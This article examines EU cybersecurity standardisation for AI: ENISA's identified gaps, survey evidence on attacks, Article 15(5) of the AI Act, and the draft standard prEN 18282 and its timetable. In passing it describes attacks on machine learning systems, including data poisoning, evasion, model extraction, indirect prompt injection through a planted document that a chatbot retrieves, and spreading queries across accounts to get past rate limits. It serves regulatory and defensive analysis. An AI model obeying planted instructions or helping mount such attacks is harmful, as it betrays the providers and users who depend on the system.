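The sentence is weak evidence of ENISA's overall position, because Polemi and Praça give no argument for it and do not repeat it in their executive summary or conclusions. In *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024), a set of conference slides from the following February, ENISA again listed standards on data traceability and testing among the things AI needed. It also asked how far standards could help make AI secure, but did not answer the question.

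According to both reports, standards in this field will become outdated. This is a reason to prefer standards that require regular testing over ones that prescribe a particular defence. Such testing depends on assessors who know the current attacks.

### What national authorities reported

Polemi and Praça surveyed national authorities to find out how ready governments were to enforce cybersecurity requirements for AI. The survey had 30 questions, 14 of them mandatory, and received 10 responses.

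Three questions were about metrics. The answers to two of them contained nothing specific to AI. In answer to the third, one country said it regularly published criteria for assessing cloud cybersecurity, including for AI. No country reported national auditors or certification bodies for the security of AI systems, or its own method for evaluating that security. Three countries had test environments, but only for information technology in general. Two offered guidance on managing AI security risks throughout a system's life. Several respondents expected to find out what to do from the AI Act. Polemi and Praça concluded that the authorities' readiness was low.

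The answers are consistent with the gaps that ENISA had described in March, but they are weak evidence for them. Ten countries are just over a third of the EU's 27 members. Even if three members had specialised auditors, a random sample of ten would miss all three about 23% of the time. The sample also wasn't random, since the authorities chose whether to reply, and those with nothing to report may have been more or less inclined to do so. An authority may also have known little about work in another ministry. The survey is more useful as a set of examples from before the Act than as a measure of Europe's readiness.

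### How often practitioners reported attacks

Polemi and Praça also cite a study of 139 practitioners in which 2.1% (three people) reported evasion attacks and 1.4% (two people) reported poisoning. They call the number of AI threats "marginal".

The study is by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, who asked people working with AI whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. Twenty-four said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions:

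| What the description concerned | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Even the five clearest cases include doubtful ones. One evasion report concerned job applicants who spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, workers at a partner company who felt threatened by automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Without the two vehicle cases, the total falls from five people to three. If all five count and all nine vague replies also concerned attacks on machine learning, the total is 14, or about 10% of the sample.

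The sample may skew the result. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for an adversarial robustness toolbox, whose members may notice attacks more readily than most. But up to a quarter of the respondents were academics without industry experience, which the researchers thought might make attacks look rarer than they are. Respondents can also report only what they notice, and backdoors and model extraction are both easy to miss. Nobody reported model extraction, but it may still have happened.

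The respondents' reasons are more useful for standards than the percentages. Many who said an attack did not matter to them cited their own set-up. In fourteen replies on poisoning, respondents said that outsiders could not reach the training data, and in seven on model theft, they said that outsiders could not query the model. Others considered the same attacks serious because they shared data among many users or let customers query their models. These differences support ENISA's fifth recommendation, to base security requirements on an analysis of each system.

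## Does the draft European standard of 2026 close the gaps?

A provider that analyses its own system still has to know which attacks it is legally expected to consider. Article 15(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists more of these attacks than the draft ENISA read for its 2023 standards report.

| | Commission's draft of 2021 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and weaknesses named | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, model flaws |
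| What the measures should do | Prevent and control | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control |

Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components, such as the "teacher" models that many firms adapt. The Act does not define confidentiality attacks, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets them as attempts to extract information about the training data or the model, which would include model extraction.

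Article 15(5) still does not clearly cover extraction. Its first sentence requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and someone who copies a model through queries alters none of these. Recital 76, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", which would include theft. Recitals are not strictly binding, though Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice gives them great weight. They also note that the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A theft that only costs the provider sales poses none of these risks, so extraction probably matters more under the Act if the copy reveals personal data or helps someone plan an evasion attack.

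### What "where appropriate" leaves open

The article requires measures against the listed attacks only "where appropriate". Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must at least assess each part of the system that the article lists, namely the training data, the pre-trained components, the inputs and the model. On this reading, a provider may decide that it does not need a particular measure, but only after making that assessment. A hospital whose diagnostic system accepts images only from its own scanners could probably justify lighter defences against evasion than a company that accepts uploads from anyone.

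The article also leaves open how strong the protection must be. High-risk systems have to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard is lower for attacks because providers have less control over attackers than over their own mistakes. Providers must consider the state of the art, and the Act allows some remaining risk if it is acceptable. An image classifier with state-of-the-art defences may still fail on a quarter of attacked images. The Act does not specify whether that failure rate is acceptable in a system that screens luggage.

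### What the draft standard contains

Working group 5 of CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 wrote prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. Its name, "Joint standardization on cybersecurity for AI systems", suggests that it links the AI and cybersecurity committees, as ENISA had recommended. The free sample of the draft contains the introduction, scope, table of contents and most of the definitions. The requirements are in the full text, which DIN, the German standards institute, sells from €149.80. Readers of the sample can judge the requirements only by their headings, much as Bezombes and colleagues had to judge unpublished drafts by their titles in 2023.

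Under those headings, the provider first describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. It then selects measures, tests the system and documents the results. The draft has separate measures for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and a short part on generative AI.

For each of the five main threats, the draft's headings follow the verbs of Article 15(5). Against data poisoning, for example, a provider might prevent tampering by restricting who can edit labels, and detect it by checking accuracy for each class. It might respond by halting retraining, and resolve the problem by training again on clean data. It could control the damage by having a person confirm the most serious decisions. In the draft, "control" means limiting the consequences of an attack over time,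 which is narrower than in ENISA's reports, where it covers any measure that reduces a risk.

The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves the ordinary protection of servers and networks to other standards, so providers need to know which problems count as AI-specific. Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with rules written by people would remove it. A backdoor learned from training data meets this test, while a stolen administrator password does not. The test works less well for evasion. An engineer could write a scoring rule by hand with the same 1,000 weights as the linear classifier described earlier, and an attacker could defeat it with the same small changes.

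### Defences, thresholds or justifications?

According to its scope clause, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a security goal. These could be approved defences, minimum test scores or questions the provider must answer. The sample suggests they are questions, but not conclusively.

None of the draft's headings names a required defence. The relevant clause is called "Select and implement measures", which suggests a choice, and a list of examples is in an informative annex, which creates no requirements. But the clause is about twelve pages long and could still require particular techniques.

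The draft seems unlikely to set numerical thresholds. Its testing clause ends with a subclause on "acceptance criteria", but the page numbers show that this is less than a page long. That is enough space to tell providers how to set their own pass marks, but hardly enough to set them for every threat and every kind of system.

The clearest evidence is the introduction's third principle, that AI security techniques "cannot be equally mature or available" for all types of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can apply alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. The committee has in effect accepted ENISA's view that some techniques are immature, and has allowed exceptions instead of delaying the standard.

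The exception could weaken the objective criteria. Providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the same company might decide both that it cannot use a technique and that its own substitute is good enough. It would apparently still be following the standard and could keep the legal presumption that its system complies. The effect depends largely on how strictly the full text limits the exception and whether the substitute has to pass the same tests. The abstract on DIN's project page omits the sentence about objective criteria without explanation.

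### ENISA's gaps one by one

The draft helps most with terminology. It defines more than 50 terms and treats "model extraction attack" as another name for model theft. Nolte and colleagues had found no established meaning for "model flaws" in machine learning research and asked whether the term covered only coding errors. The draft's definition also covers design choices and insufficient constraints on a model's behaviour.

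Some of the draft's definitions overlap. Its definition of "data poisoning" goes beyond ENISA's usage by including tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use. If someone plants a document with hidden instructions in a company's library and the company's chatbot retrieves it, this is both data poisoning and what the draft calls "indirect prompt injection". The provider would have to work out which measures apply.

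ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on security threats to AI systems, could help align these terms beyond Europe. The working group adapted its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from that document. But ISO/IEC 27090 was still a draft in May 2026, and as guidance it would not set requirements for assessors to check.

prEN 18282 has no separate heading for traceability. The draft has subclauses on identifying assets and on linking threats to vulnerabilities and measures, but these would not necessarily show which models were trained on poisoned records. Other groups are working on parts of traceability. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists European drafts on logging and on dataset governance, both unfinished in July 2026.

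EN 304 223, a European Standard that ETSI published around the start of 2026, fills more of the traceability gap. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including tracking assets, securing the supply chain and documenting data and models, though no standard can guarantee that developers keep good records. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act, so following ETSI's standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

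prEN 18282 responds directly to ENISA on testing. It has subclauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Another covers the points in a system's life that trigger testing. The subclause on what testers should assume about the attacker's knowledge may matter most, because defensive distillation might pass if a provider could assume that attackers know nothing of its defence.

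The choice of metric could matter as much. Nolte and colleagues describe a common measure of robustness, the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy on altered data. A model with a smaller difference counts as more robust. Suppose one classifier gets 94% of ordinary images and 74% of attacked ones right, while another gets 60% and 50%. The second counts as more robust because its accuracy drops by 10 points rather than 20, although it does worse on both kinds of image. A provider free to choose its metric could pick the one that makes its system look best. According to Portail Qualité, ISO and IEC have already published standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but a series on testing AI was still in development in July 2026.

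The draft does least to close the gap in assessors' competence, since the topic appears in none of its headings. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which is a different job from testing a classifier against an adaptive attacker. Two documents on assessing the conformity of AI systems were still unfinished in July 2026. The one new European standard on professional competence in the Luxembourg list is for AI ethicists.

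The draft's scope also includes organisational measures, although its annex of organisational controls is only a recommendation. Article 15(5) of the Act mentions only technical solutions, whereas other EU laws on data protection and network security require organisational measures too. Nolte and colleagues found it unclear whether providers had to take such measures under the Act.

### Can the rest of the system make up for a weak model?

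The main reply to worries about immature defences came from the JRC, which argued in its 2023 report for the European Commission that the Act regulates whole systems, so a provider can surround a weak model with other safeguards. The JRC added that some AI techniques are not ready for high-risk uses unless the provider deals adequately with their weaknesses elsewhere in the system.

Suppose an attacker fools an image classifier in 26% of attempts, and a second check catches 80% of the cases that get through. The attacker's success rate falls to about 5% (0.26 × 0.2), assuming the second check works just as well on images designed to fool the first. If the second check is another classifier trained on similar pictures, the same altered image may fool both, and the rate could stay close to 26%.

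Query limits have a similar weakness. With a limit of 50 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 1,000 queries takes 20 days, but someone with 20 accounts can finish it in one day.

Nolte and colleagues agree that complex models cannot resist every attack. They question how anyone would assess the whole system, since machine learning researchers mostly study models. They read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, followed by an overall assessment that accounts for how the safeguards depend on one another. The figures of 5% and 26% show how much difference that dependence can make. On this reading, a provider would still have to test the model even if it had added other safeguards.

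*Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, 2024), by scientists behind the JRC report, also lists the diversity and complexity of AI among the obstacles to meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirement. A method for judging a luggage scanner might be of little use for a system that ranks job applicants.

Many of the safeguards that could compensate for a weak model are conventional, such as passwords and separate networks, and prEN 18282 leaves these to other standards. An assessor would therefore have to combine evidence gathered under several standards to decide whether the whole system is secure enough.

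### When could the standard take effect?

Lithuania's standards body took comments on the draft from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and DIN closed its consultation on 15 July. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the outcome. In early November, DIN still listed only the May draft. By early December, there was no sign of a formal vote or a citation in the Official Journal. iTeh, an online seller of standards, gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

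prEN 18282 may not go to a formal vote. In October 2025 the standards bodies' technical board agreed that key AI standards could skip the vote if the public enquiry was positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025). CEN and CENELEC (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If they use the measure for prEN 18282, a loophole that a reviewer found in the acceptance criteria in June 2026 would remain in the first edition.

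In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho also called on the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent.

The progress of EN 18286, the committee's standard on quality management, suggests when the Commission might cite prEN 18282. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC expected to start the public enquiry on EN 18286 within weeks, and its formal vote closed in June 2026, according to iTeh's listing. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. The process took about a year, and at the same pace the Commission would cite prEN 18282 around May 2027, though disputes over its technical content could delay it.

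That would be in time for the Act's new dates. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk requirements by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. Under the original timetable, the first requirements would have applied less than three weeks after the enquiry on prEN 18282 closed. The Commission had originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025.

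ENISA has pointed to certification, the other possible route to a presumption of conformity. In February 2024 it wanted certification requirements to reflect both the risk and the cost to companies. Nolte and colleagues see a mismatch between EU certification law, which counts accidental events as cyber threats, and Article 15(5), which concerns deliberate attacks. A certificate would give a provider the presumption only for the requirements of the Act that it covered.

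At an ENISA webinar in April 2025, the AI Office (2025), the Commission department that helps enforce the AI Act, said that standards would play a key role. It also described a single conformity assessment for AI products covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products. ENISA itself does not appear to have published an assessment of prEN 18282.
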